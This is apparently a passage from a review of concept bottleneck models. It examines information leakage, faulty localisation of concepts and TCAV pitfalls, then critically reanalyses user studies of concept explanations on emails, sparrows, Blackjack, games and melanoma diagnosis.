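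*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this kind of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the answer Y if its predicted value Ĉ is more informative about Y than its true value C, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). For example, half the emails in an urgent batch might be fraudulent, with the model predicting 0.55 for "urgent" on every genuine email and 0.95 on every fraudulent one. The true value is "urgent" for every email, so I(C; Y) is 0. The predicted value separates the two groups perfectly, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit. A value can also leak information about another concept on the list.

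### Why separate training does not prevent it

Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards the encoder for any information that improves the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues reported this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and suggested training the encoder separately, so that the answers cannot influence it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage occurs even when the encoder is trained separately.

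The researchers trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and their true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The encoder's probabilities for the two concepts still varied with each image's distance from the boundary it had learned for fours or fives. This variation preserved some of the differences between the other digits, and the predictor used it to classify them.

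Even meaningless concepts can work this way. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and labelled the images on one side of each boundary as having a "concept". They then predicted whether the digit in each image was odd or even, using either soft concept values, which can be fractions, or hard ones, which are only 0 or 1.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
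|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A hundred yes-or-no facts about an image describe it fairly well, whatever they mean, so the rise in the hard column is not necessarily leakage. But it shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that a model's concepts are relevant. In a medical example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a model's value for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well without tremors and the disease being strongly related in the data.

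### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on artificial data in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. When the concept was unrelated to the answer, rounding cut accuracy from 86% to about 50%, removing only accuracy the model should not have had.

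Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. In another of their datasets, the concept could not be determined for any example with one of the two answers, so the uncertainty helped predict the answer. Rounding cut accuracy on that dataset from 99.7% to 51.9%. The researchers brought it back to 95.2% with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder many times with randomly chosen units switched off. They rounded the result of each run and then averaged the rounded results. On a dataset where the uncertain cases were less clear-cut, the same method reached only 59.5%.

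With real photographs, the accuracy lost by limiting leakage depends on how much the concept list leaves out. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared Koh and colleagues' original design with a hard-valued one on bird species, using eight underlying networks. The hard version was more accurate with five of them and at most 1.5 percentage points worse with the other three. However, the usual 112 bird attributes fully distinguish the species in this dataset. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of them, an independently trained bottleneck (which leaks little) identified 47.6% of birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model with extra routes for information.

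Those extra routes were unnamed units beside the named concepts. They are meant to carry the information missing from the named concepts, so that each named value reflects only its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a toy problem where the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are present. A model that knows the true values of only two concepts can be sure when they agree, which is half the time, and must otherwise guess, so it can reach 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units exceeded 90% because its values for the two named concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an unnamed unit kept the accuracy high, but that unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still leaked information about it.

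In the same toy problem, heavily penalising concept errors during training kept the values closer to their labels but significantly reduced accuracy. Concept whitening, which makes the concept units uncorrelated with one another, still leaked information, partly because uncorrelated quantities can be closely related. For example, a number and its square can have zero correlation even though the first determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising mutual information between units instead, if the concepts are independent. Medical concepts are often not independent, because signs of the same disease tend to occur together.

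### Right concept, wrong part of the image

An encoder can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of an image. Huang and colleagues show a bottleneck model that gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of a bird. A heat map placed the evidence on the underside of the bird's body. When the researchers removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

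This can happen when certain foreheads and bellies usually occur together, so that either one predicts the other. The encoder then fails on a bird with an unusual combination, and an attacker who knows which cue the encoder really uses could exploit this weakness.

To measure the problem, Huang and colleagues used bird photographs in which annotators had marked the position of each body part. For each concept tied to a body part, they found the point that most influenced the prediction and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around it. The concept scored 1 for that photograph if the marked body part lay inside the box and 0 if not. They averaged these scores over all photographs showing the concept, then over all concepts.

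| | Location score across eight networks | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck model | 11.7–26.2% | 77.2–81.5% |
| Hard-valued bottleneck model | 10.4–28.1% | 76.9–82.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 42.4–70.5% | 78.6–83.7% |

Rounding the values barely changed the location score, so this remedy for leakage does not ensure that the encoder uses the right part of the image. Huang and colleagues attribute poor localization to a common step that averages features across the whole image before the network predicts any concept. Their model compares each region with learned examples of body parts, and training penalties encourage it to predict concepts about the same part from the same region. It located concepts more accurately without becoming less accurate at identifying species.

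The comparison somewhat favours the new model because the researchers located the older models' evidence with a heat map method and their own model's evidence with its built-in region maps. In a second test, which used neither kind of map, they blanked out the relevant body part and checked how well the model still predicted the concept. Accuracy fell more for the full model than for a version without the extra penalties, which is what we would expect if the full model relies more on the right part. Even so, at the best score, the evidence was in the wrong place in nearly a third of cases.

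### Auditing concepts in eye scans

Few medical datasets mark the position of every concept, but an auditor can still hide parts of an image and see which concept values change. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConceptSMILE* with 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections. They audited three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They tested MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about each concept.

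The audit divides each photograph into about seven regions and creates 50 copies with different combinations of regions blacked out. It records how much each concept score changes in each copy, then fits a simpler model that predicts the change from which regions are hidden. This shows which regions matter most for each concept. The researchers also checked whether hiding more of the evidence for a concept changed its score more, whether an irrelevant date or hospital logo on the image changed the explanation, and whether repeated runs gave consistent results.

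The results differed more by concept than by system. For the vision-language model, the correlation between hiding the blood vessels and a change in the vessel score was 0.58 to 0.71 across the four collections. The correlation for lesions was 0.18 to 0.45 and was not statistically significant in any collection. MedSAM's correlation for lesions was higher, at 0.41 to 0.62, but significant in only two collections. Its explanations for the optic disc hardly changed when the researchers added a date, with an overlap of 0.96 to 0.98 (1 means identical). For blood vessels, adding a logo reduced the overlap to between 0.25 and 0.43.

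A single score for a whole system would hide these differences, and a doctor needs to know which concepts to doubt. But the low figures for lesions are hard to interpret. The model may rely on the wrong evidence, or the seven regions may be too large to isolate small lesions. Blacked-out patches also look unlike any real retina, as Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge. Neither system made a diagnosis from the concepts, so the audit tests whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image, not whether a diagnosis depends on the concept.

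### When concept vectors mislead

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, describes three properties of the concept vectors used in TCAV that can produce misleading explanations.

The first is inconsistency between layers. An analyst looking for "stripes" has to choose a layer, and vectors from different layers affect the network differently, so the TCAV score can depend on that choice. Nicolson recommends computing vectors for several layers.

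Vectors can also be entangled, meaning that the vector for one concept points partly towards another. Nicolson studied this with artificial images of coloured shapes, making red and triangles occur together more and more often. Suppose a network has two activations, the first responding to red and the second to triangles, and its score depends only on triangles, so the gradient is (0, 1). A clean vector for red would be (1, 0), and its dot product with the gradient would be 0. If most of the red examples were triangles, the vector might instead be (0.8, 0.6). The dot product would then be 0.6, and in TCAV red would appear to raise the score. TCAV's usual check against random pictures does not catch this, because the result is not random. An analyst can check for entanglement by seeing whether the vectors of related concepts overlap more than expected.

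Finally, a vector can depend on where the concept appeared in the example pictures. If the examples have stripes only on the left, the vector is tuned to stripes on the left. Nicolson proposes detecting this by mapping each vector's strength across the image.

The thesis then examines how these properties affect explanations of a network that classifies melanoma. Nicolson built vectors for medical concepts, using a labelled collection of skin images, and for potential confounders, which are features that could mislead the classifier. For the medical concepts, he compared vectors trained against random images with vectors trained against images labelled as lacking the concept. For the confounders, he compared training with and without mirrored copies of the examples. These choices matter because a concept vector captures whatever separates the two sets of images used to train it, including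 differences the analyst did not intend. If two skin signs usually occur together, a high score for one may be due to the other.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that relies only on the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. First, the named concepts and the leaked information should together contain everything in the input that is relevant to the answer. Second, the model's information about each named concept should be in the part of that concept's value that a user changes when intervening, separate from the rest.

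To encourage this, the developer adds a training penalty for wrong answers that the model gives when every named concept has its true value. The penalty favors a predictor that takes each concept from its proper place and uses the remaining units for what the list lacks. The bird model that reached 73.3% accuracy was trained this way and had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It detected the named concepts about as well as the strict model and benefited more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in this model and in the strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two separately trained copies of the strict model. Without the added penalty, the average was 2.0.

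This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, and it goes beyond Mahinpei and colleagues' result with a single unnamed unit, which had no such penalty. But it does not help a user who reads the concept list as the full reason for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a leaky model's reasoning cannot be fully reconstructed, but replies that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions.

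Explaining why a bird belongs to its species is different from explaining why the model gave its answer. An incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain the species. But if the predictor receives only hard values for the named concepts, the list fully determines the model's answer, so two birds with the same list always get the same answer. If the predictor also receives 500 unnamed units, those two birds can get different answers for reasons the screen doesn't show.

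The overlap in the largest weights does not show how much the named concepts contribute in total either, because it compares units one at a time. If five named concepts each add 1.0 to a score and 500 unnamed units each add 0.02, the named concepts contribute 5 and the unnamed units 10. When the predictor is a weighted sum, as here, a designer could calculate the unnamed share and display it as "other evidence", so that the list no longer misleads readers by appearing complete. This would not work for the urgency value in the email example, because the hidden information is contained in the concept's own number.

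Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves unanswered the objection that leakage can make interventions much less effective when new inputs differ from the training data. This matters in the settings where people most want explanations, because hospitals change scanners and fraudsters change tactics.

### What a correction can show

Intervening on a concept can mislead a user who is trying to test an explanation. In the one-concept fraud model, suppose a user reads the first email, agrees that it is urgent and sets the value to 1 to confirm this. The score rises from −2.0 to 2.5 and the fraud probability from 0.12 to 0.92. The screen shows the concept as "present" both before and after the edit, but the label flips because the edit erased the trace of the order number. She would probably conclude that urgency was the deciding factor.

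Even if the encoder computes "grey forehead" from a bird's belly, correcting that value may also correct the predicted species for that photograph. The correction shows how the predictor uses the value labelled "grey forehead", but not whether the model ever uses the part of the image that shows the forehead.

A user can therefore learn about the model's reasoning from a correction only if the model uses the concept as named. A single surprising flip does not prove that it doesn't, since the 0.55 may have reflected uncertainty about the concept that the user has now resolved. But a developer can check by making the same kind of edit on many test cases, using the annotators' values. If the answers tend to get worse, as they did in one of Koh and colleagues' jointly trained knee models, the model is not using the concepts as named.

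## Do concept explanations help people who are not experts in the task?

Only an experiment with people can show whether a concept list improves anyone's decisions, even if a developer has checked the list against thousands of annotated examples. The main evidence comes from two experiments by Bogani and colleagues with 705 members of the British public, recruited online. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows.

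The researchers chose two tasks that differ in how familiar they are and how easy their concepts are to judge. Most people have some practice at spotting suspicious emails, but they can disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone". The other task involved sparrows, which few people know, though almost anyone can see whether a bird's chest is striped.

### Two tasks, four kinds of support

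Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions. One group had no support, and a second saw only the model's label (label-only). A third saw the label and the boxes for the model's six concepts but could not change the boxes (fixed concepts), and a fourth could edit them. For every participant with AI support, the model was right on eight items and wrong on two, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. The researchers warned participants that the system made mistakes and never told them whether their answers were right.

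They also removed the senders' addresses from the emails because the model had no concept for a suspicious address. This made the experiment a cleaner test of the concepts, but the people reading the emails lost one of the best clues to fraud.

| | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Accuracy on sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

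Researchers judge such differences with a p value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the conditions were equivalent. By convention, a value below .05 counts as statistically significant. Bogani and colleagues raised each p value according to the number of comparisons they made, since testing many pairs would otherwise produce some false positives.

People classified emails more accurately with any of the three kinds of AI support than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. The benefit of concepts appeared only on emails that the model misclassified, where people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time and people with label-only support 55% (p = .047). The model misclassified one email in five, so the 13-point gain on those emails adds 2.6 points to overall accuracy, enough to account for the whole gap between 81% and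 83%.

These participants resisted wrong advice and followed correct advice no less often, which is what designers hope for. But the result is fragile, because the group with editable concepts saw the same boxes, and its advantage over label-only support on these emails was smaller and not significant. If seeing the concepts protects people from errors, it should have protected both groups.

With sparrows, both concept groups were significantly more accurate than people without support, while the label-only group was not. However, neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group (p = 1 for fixed concepts and .637 for editable ones), so the results do not show that concepts work better than labels. The reported figures imply that, compared with label-only support, editable concepts multiplied the odds of a right answer by somewhere between 0.93 and 2.07, before any correction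 for multiple comparisons, which is consistent with either no benefit or a large one.

The gain also came from a different source. When the model classified a sparrow correctly, people were right 74% of the time without support, 85% with the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones. When the model was wrong, fixed concepts gave no advantage over the label. Any benefit of fixed concepts on sparrows therefore came from people following correct advice more often, and it would shrink if the model made more mistakes.

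### The case for editable concepts

Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people who interact with a bottleneck model do better than people who see only its label. They base this on a second analysis of the sparrow experiment, which leaves out 30 of the 86 people who could edit concepts because they never did so. This raises the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = .049).

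The exclusion is a problem because it applies to only one group. Random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same share of careful and careless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two thirds of people are careful and get 83% right, one third are careless and get 71% right, and editing has no effect. Both groups then average 79%. If the careless people are the ones who never click on a box, dropping them raises the editable group's average to 83%. The label-only group keeps its careless people and stays at 79%, so a four-point gap appears even though editing had no effect.

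Something like this may have happened here. For the group's average to rise from 83% to 86%, the 30 excluded people must have averaged about 77%. Nobody can identify their counterparts in the label-only group, because that group had no boxes to ignore. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn about this kind of mistake, which includes dropping participants because of something the treatment could have affected. An experimenter could instead ask everyone beforehand how much they like exploring new software, and compare only the keen explorers in each group. But Blackwell (2025) points out that asking first can also bias the result, if the questions prime people to react differently to the treatment.

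Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. They argue that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because excluding people who never edited did not produce a comparable improvement with emails, where 31 of 87 people never did. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. The exclusion raised the editable group's odds of a right answer, relative to label-only support, from 1.15 to 1.41 times with emails and from 1.39 to 1.89 times with sparrows. The shift was smaller for emails and did not reach significance, but it went in the same direction. Motivation may also matter more in an unfamiliar task, where a careless person has no habits to rely on.

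Comparing editable concepts with label-only support also fails to isolate the effect of editing, because people with editable concepts both see the concepts and can change them. Isolating that effect requires a comparison with people who saw fixed concepts. On sparrows, the editable group scored 83% and the fixed group 82%. Even after the exclusion, the difference between 86% and 82% is not significant (p = .710). If the option to edit does nothing for people who never use it, the one-point gap across the whole group implies a gain of about a point and a half for those who edited.

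The sparrow experiment also excluded participants unevenly across its groups. Of the 196 people removed for failing an attention check, 130 had no AI support, 38 were in the label-only group, 19 had fixed concepts and nine had editable ones. The researchers suspect that people without support were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions. If the excluded people were just careless, the groups without concepts were left with more attentive participants, and the experiment understates the benefit of concepts. The researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 so they could fill the depleted groups. Analysing only those 400 did not change the results.

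### When people edited, and when it paid off

People were more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. These averages include the third of participants who never edited. Those who did edit changed about half of the wrong concepts on sparrows and a third on emails, so they still left many errors uncorrected.

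On sparrows, participants were right in 88% of the cases where they edited at least one concept and 79% of the cases where they edited none. On emails there was no significant difference (82% and 83%). The sparrow result holds among people who edited at least once, so it does not come only from the 30 who never edited. This does not prove that editing helps, because people chose when to edit, and may have done so when they were paying attention or could clearly see that something was wrong.

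Differences between the models may explain the difference between the tasks. The email model is right on 92.3% of test emails when it detects the concepts itself, and its predictor is right on 93% when given the annotated values. Even perfect corrections would therefore barely improve its accuracy. The sparrow model is right on 81.4% of test photographs, but its predictor is right on all of them when given the annotated values, because the dataset assigns the same attributes to every bird of a species. Developers can make this comparison before recruiting users. If the annotated values barely improve a model's accuracy, letting users edit the concepts is unlikely to improve their decisions.

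Users also have to know which concept values are correct. When two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present in the study's items, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Some of the "errors" that email users did not correct were probably matters of opinion, but others were clear misses by the encoder. On test emails, it detected only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply.

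### Trust, confidence and wrong concepts

Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the email groups or between the sparrow groups. Ratings did differ on one of the questionnaire's eight statements, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating for emails was 3.5 among people who edited concepts and 4 among those with label-only support. For sparrows, the medians were 4 and 5, respectively.

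Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the concepts may have undermined trust. The difference appeared on the same statement in both experiments, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But it is again significant only after excluding the people who never edited, and people who already doubted the system may have been more inclined to edit it. The lower ratings were also not better calibrated, because the statement was true. The model was right on 80% of the items, and unaided participants were right on 76% and 73%.

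People's confidence in their own answers changed little. In the sparrow task, people who could edit the concepts were more confident than people without support (a median of 4 against 3, on a scale from 0 to 6), but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label. In the email task, confidence did not differ between any of the groups.

A questionnaire about "the system" cannot separate trust in the concepts from trust in the label. The researchers therefore ran a supplementary analysis of behaviour, using only sparrows that the model had classified correctly, to test whether wrong concepts on the screen led people to reject a correct label. With fixed concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds that a person answered correctly by 0.72. With editable concepts, the odds did not fall (the multiplier is 1.12 in the paper's text and 1.21 in its table).

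The two multipliers differ significantly from each other (p = .042), but neither differs significantly from 1, which would mean no effect. No photograph had more than two wrong concepts, so the analysis covered only a narrow range of errors. The difference fits the idea that a visible mistake makes people suspicious of the whole prediction unless they can correct it and see whether the label changes. In a high-stakes setting, that suspicion would lead people to rely too little on a model whose answers are better than its explanations.

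### Advice in a card game

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of bottleneck models on 104 people, mostly university staff and students, and a small study of clinicians. Each of the 104 played 15 games of Blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. From the second game on, a model that read the cards from an image recommended a move. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

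Half the participants used an accurate model, which chose the right move for 98.9% of test hands. The others used one that was right for 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Within each half, 13 people saw only the recommended move, 13 also saw the concepts, 13 could edit the concepts, and 13 could edit the concepts and also saw heat maps.

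| | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

The advantage of fixed concepts over the recommendation alone is significant (p = .042), but only in a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about .084. Editing made no significant difference. In the last row, it appears to have helped with the inaccurate model, but players chose whether to edit, which is the same weakness as in the sparrow analysis. Only 23 of the 52 people who could edit did, leaving a handful in each cell.

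The study does show how people explore a model. Players made about two thirds of their 243 edits on the inaccurate model. Most edits were more than simple corrections, as people tried intermediate values or moved the same slider several times, apparently to see how the recommendation would change. Players edited less as the session went on, except on concepts the model had got wrong, which they kept changing at a steady rate.

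Because the model was accurate, the experiment could also reveal under-reliance, which the sparrow and email experiments could not. Players who always followed the model would have made the correct move almost every time, but even the best group did so only 91.0% of the time. Some players may have preferred their own strategy. Concepts may have reduced this under-reliance, but they did not remove it.

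Bogani and colleagues criticise the study for its small groups and for offering sliders to change yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. They also point out that no group played without the model. Everyone played their only unaided games first, when they had the least practice, so the study cannot measure how much the model's advice helped.

### Concepts as lessons

A concept explanation may also teach people something they can use later without the model. In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), beginners played a game unaided, watched an expert player, and then played unaided again. The expert was an AI system, though the researchers did not tell participants this. Some participants saw a reason for each of its moves, for example that a move blocked the opponent from winning. A separate model chose these reasons by matching positions to concepts, so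 they did not necessarily describe how the expert chose its moves. This matters less for teaching than for advice, because a good reason for a move is useful whether or not the expert relied on it.

In a study of 75 people playing Connect 4, where players try to line up four tokens, those who saw concepts improved by about 0.22 points per move, while the score of those who saw no explanation fell by 0.04. Naming the expert's move or showing its estimated value did not help. However, the scoring favoured those who saw concepts. Players earned ten points for a win and five for blocking one, but also a point for taking the centre or making three in a row, which the explanations had just taught that group to do. The scores therefore show that people learned to apply the concepts, but are weaker evidence that they won more games.

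Das and colleagues tested concept explanations with 105 people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. The expert acts many times a second, and nearly every action came with the same list of reasons, such as reducing speed, reducing tilt and moving towards the centre. People who saw the full lists did no better than people who saw no explanation. Scores rose significantly only when the researchers both cut each list to the concepts that mattered at that moment and merged repeated explanations into one. In both games, participants in every group tended to believe they had improved, including those who saw no explanations.

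With 15 people in each group, these experiments could detect only large effects. They also did not test decision support, because participants saw no explanations while making scored moves.

### Three conditions for a benefit

Bogani and colleagues propose that a bottleneck model is most likely to help when users find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts, and actively use the option to edit them. All three conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from comparing two tasks that differ in much more than difficulty and the clarity of the concepts. The email task uses text and the sparrow task uses photographs, and correcting the concepts could improve the sparrow model far more than the email model. Any of these differences could explain why editing was associated with better answers only in the sparrow task.

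The condition about difficulty concerns how hard a task feels. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers on emails and 12% on sparrows, although their unaided accuracy was almost the same, at 76% and 73%. The email participants did not ignore the model, since even its label alone raised their accuracy, but people who feel sure of themselves may well ignore an explanation.

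The results for recognisable concepts are mixed. People agreed more easily on the sparrow concepts and corrected them more selectively, but an explanation significantly helped people resist wrong advice only with the vaguer email concepts. Some of the sparrow concepts were also shown under inaccurate names. To make the names easier to understand, the researchers displayed the dataset's "brown crown" as "crested head" and described it to participants as a small tuft of feathers. They changed "buff nape", the colour of the back of the neck, to "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant could check these concepts carefully against the photograph and still be judging a different feature from the one the encoder had learned to detect.

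Active use has the weakest support, because in both the sparrow and the Blackjack studies the people who edited had chosen to do so. An experimenter could test it by requiring a randomly chosen group to check every concept before answering. Testing the other two conditions would take at least four tasks, one for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar task and clear or vague concepts. Some should offer more than two possible answers. In a choice between two sparrows, a person who sees that the model is wrong also knows the right answer, but among 200 species she would still have to find it.

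## Do concept explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

The people in the email, sparrow and Blackjack experiments had to judge concepts that few of them used in daily life. Dermatologists learn to look for named features when they examine a suspicious mole, so they are better able to check a listed feature against the image and may notice when it isn't there.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether concept explanations help clinicians tell melanoma from nevi (ordinary moles) in dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The 116 participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one nurse consultant.

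### A model that counts warning signs

The researchers compiled ten criteria for melanoma, such as grey patterns and black dots near the edge of the lesion, and eight for nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with these criteria. They already knew each diagnosis, so they selected the criteria that supported it and outlined where they saw them.

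A neural network learned to detect the criteria, and a fixed rule gave a diagnosis of melanoma if the network detected at least two melanoma criteria and nevus otherwise. This is a bottleneck model whose predictor only counts criteria, so anyone who knows which ones the network detected can work out the diagnosis.

An extra training penalty pushed the network to find each criterion in the region that the dermatologists had outlined. This reduces the risk of predicting the right concept from the wrong part of the image. The network's heat maps were on average 36 times as strong inside the lesion as around it, compared with four times for an ordinary network. The two networks diagnosed about equally well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi classified correctly, was 81% for the network trained to find the criteria and 80% for the ordinary one.

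Clinicians saw the criteria as text, marked "strong evidence" or "some evidence", with outlines on the image showing where the model had found them. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heat maps because the colours hid the lesion. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the text and the outlines each contributed, because the explanation combined them.

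### More agreement, but hardly more accuracy

Each clinician diagnosed 15 images in each of three phases, at least two weeks apart. In the first phase, they worked without AI and had to justify each diagnosis by selecting criteria from the researchers' list. In the second, they saw the model's label, and in the third, they saw the label with its explanation. The lesions were the same in every phase, but the researchers did not tell the clinicians this.

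| | No AI | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The label raised accuracy by about six points. The explanation added less than one more, which was not significant (p = .34).

Explanations made clinicians agree with the model slightly more often (p = .009). The rise in agreement with wrong predictions was not significant (p = .126), but it isn't safe to ignore, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9.

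The table also allows a rough estimate of how often clinicians agreed with the model when it was right. If it was right on 81% of the images, clinicians accepted about 80% of its correct predictions without explanations and 82% with them. Explanations would then have gained about 1.5 right answers per 100 diagnoses and lost about 0.9. Even with explanations, clinicians rejected nearly a fifth of the correct predictions and accepted two thirds of the wrong ones. They would have scored higher by always following the model. However, some of the agreement with wrong predictions is not reliance on the model, because a lesion that misleads the model may also mislead a dermatologist.

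### How much did trust rise?

After each diagnosis, clinicians rated their trust in the model's decision and their confidence in their own, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%. But averages given elsewhere in the paper imply that each rating rose by only about 3.5%, with trust going from about 6.7 to 7.0 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8.

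The difference probably arises because the researchers calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages. If one trust rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%. The average change is then +25%, although the average rating stays at 3.

Clinicians' trust also barely changed with the model's stated certainty, averaging 6.95 when the model reported strong evidence for at least one criterion and 6.96 when it did not. The researchers calibrated the model so that its uncertain predictions would be wrong more often. If they were, clinicians' trust was poorly calibrated. Their confidence was slightly higher for certain predictions (7.82) than for uncertain ones (7.69).

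Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether the model agreed with them. Across the two phases with AI, trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician and the model agreed on the diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. Such ratings are weak evidence of whether a clinician would notice a mistake that she shares with the model.

Agreement on the reasons mattered much less. The researchers scored the overlap between the criteria each clinician had selected in the first phase and those the model detected, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the model somewhat more if the overlap was greater (correlation 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative. The model's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a label that one annotator had used for most nevi and that many participants did not accept.

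Dermatologists also disagreed among themselves. The criteria that two clinicians chose for the same lesion had an average overlap of only 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between a clinician and the model. If the model shows a criterion that a dermatologist would not have chosen, this is therefore only weak evidence of a mistake, because a colleague might well have chosen it.

### The eye-tracking study

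A later experiment by the same group did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the label only and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). Over 16 images, that is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

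Most participants worked at their own computers while a webcam tracked their eyes, and their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Another 25 used a dedicated eye tracker on site, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. This second increase was nearly as large as the first, so it probably failed to reach statistical significance because the group was small.

The researchers suggest three reasons why this experiment found a significant gain when the earlier one had not. Participants only had to give a diagnosis, without rating trust and confidence. The model was more accurate, at 86.5%, and the screen showed only its most confident explanation. But the two results may not conflict, since a true gain of one or two points would fit both, judging from the p values.

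The eye-tracking experiment also used a different kind of model. The earlier network could learn only from annotated images, which limited its accuracy on new ones. Chanda and colleagues gave the new network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria so that it could also learn from unannotated images. Its diagnosis does not follow from the criteria, so it could in principle detect two melanoma criteria and still diagnose a nevus. Its explanations can still point dermatologists to features worth checking, but the dermatologists' gain in accuracy is not evidence that faithful explanations help.

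The eye trackers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second. Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the model.

| Average fixations per image | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the model | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the model | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Disagreement may have led dermatologists to look longer or resulted from their doing so, and difficult lesions could have caused both. The higher counts with explanations are not evidence of deeper thought, since there was more on the screen to look at. When the model was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases, so there is no sign that explanations made dermatologists look harder at its mistakes.

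In the same data, dermatologists agreed with the model 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them, counting only cases with usable eye tracking. Since the model was usually right, this extra agreement could account for part of the gain.

The experiments also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians who used dermoscopy more regularly gained slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used it did best with the label alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The eye-tracking study found no such relationship, but it measured years of experience instead of how regularly clinicians used dermoscopy. A dermatologist can practise for many years without using these criteria often.

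### The same images in the same order

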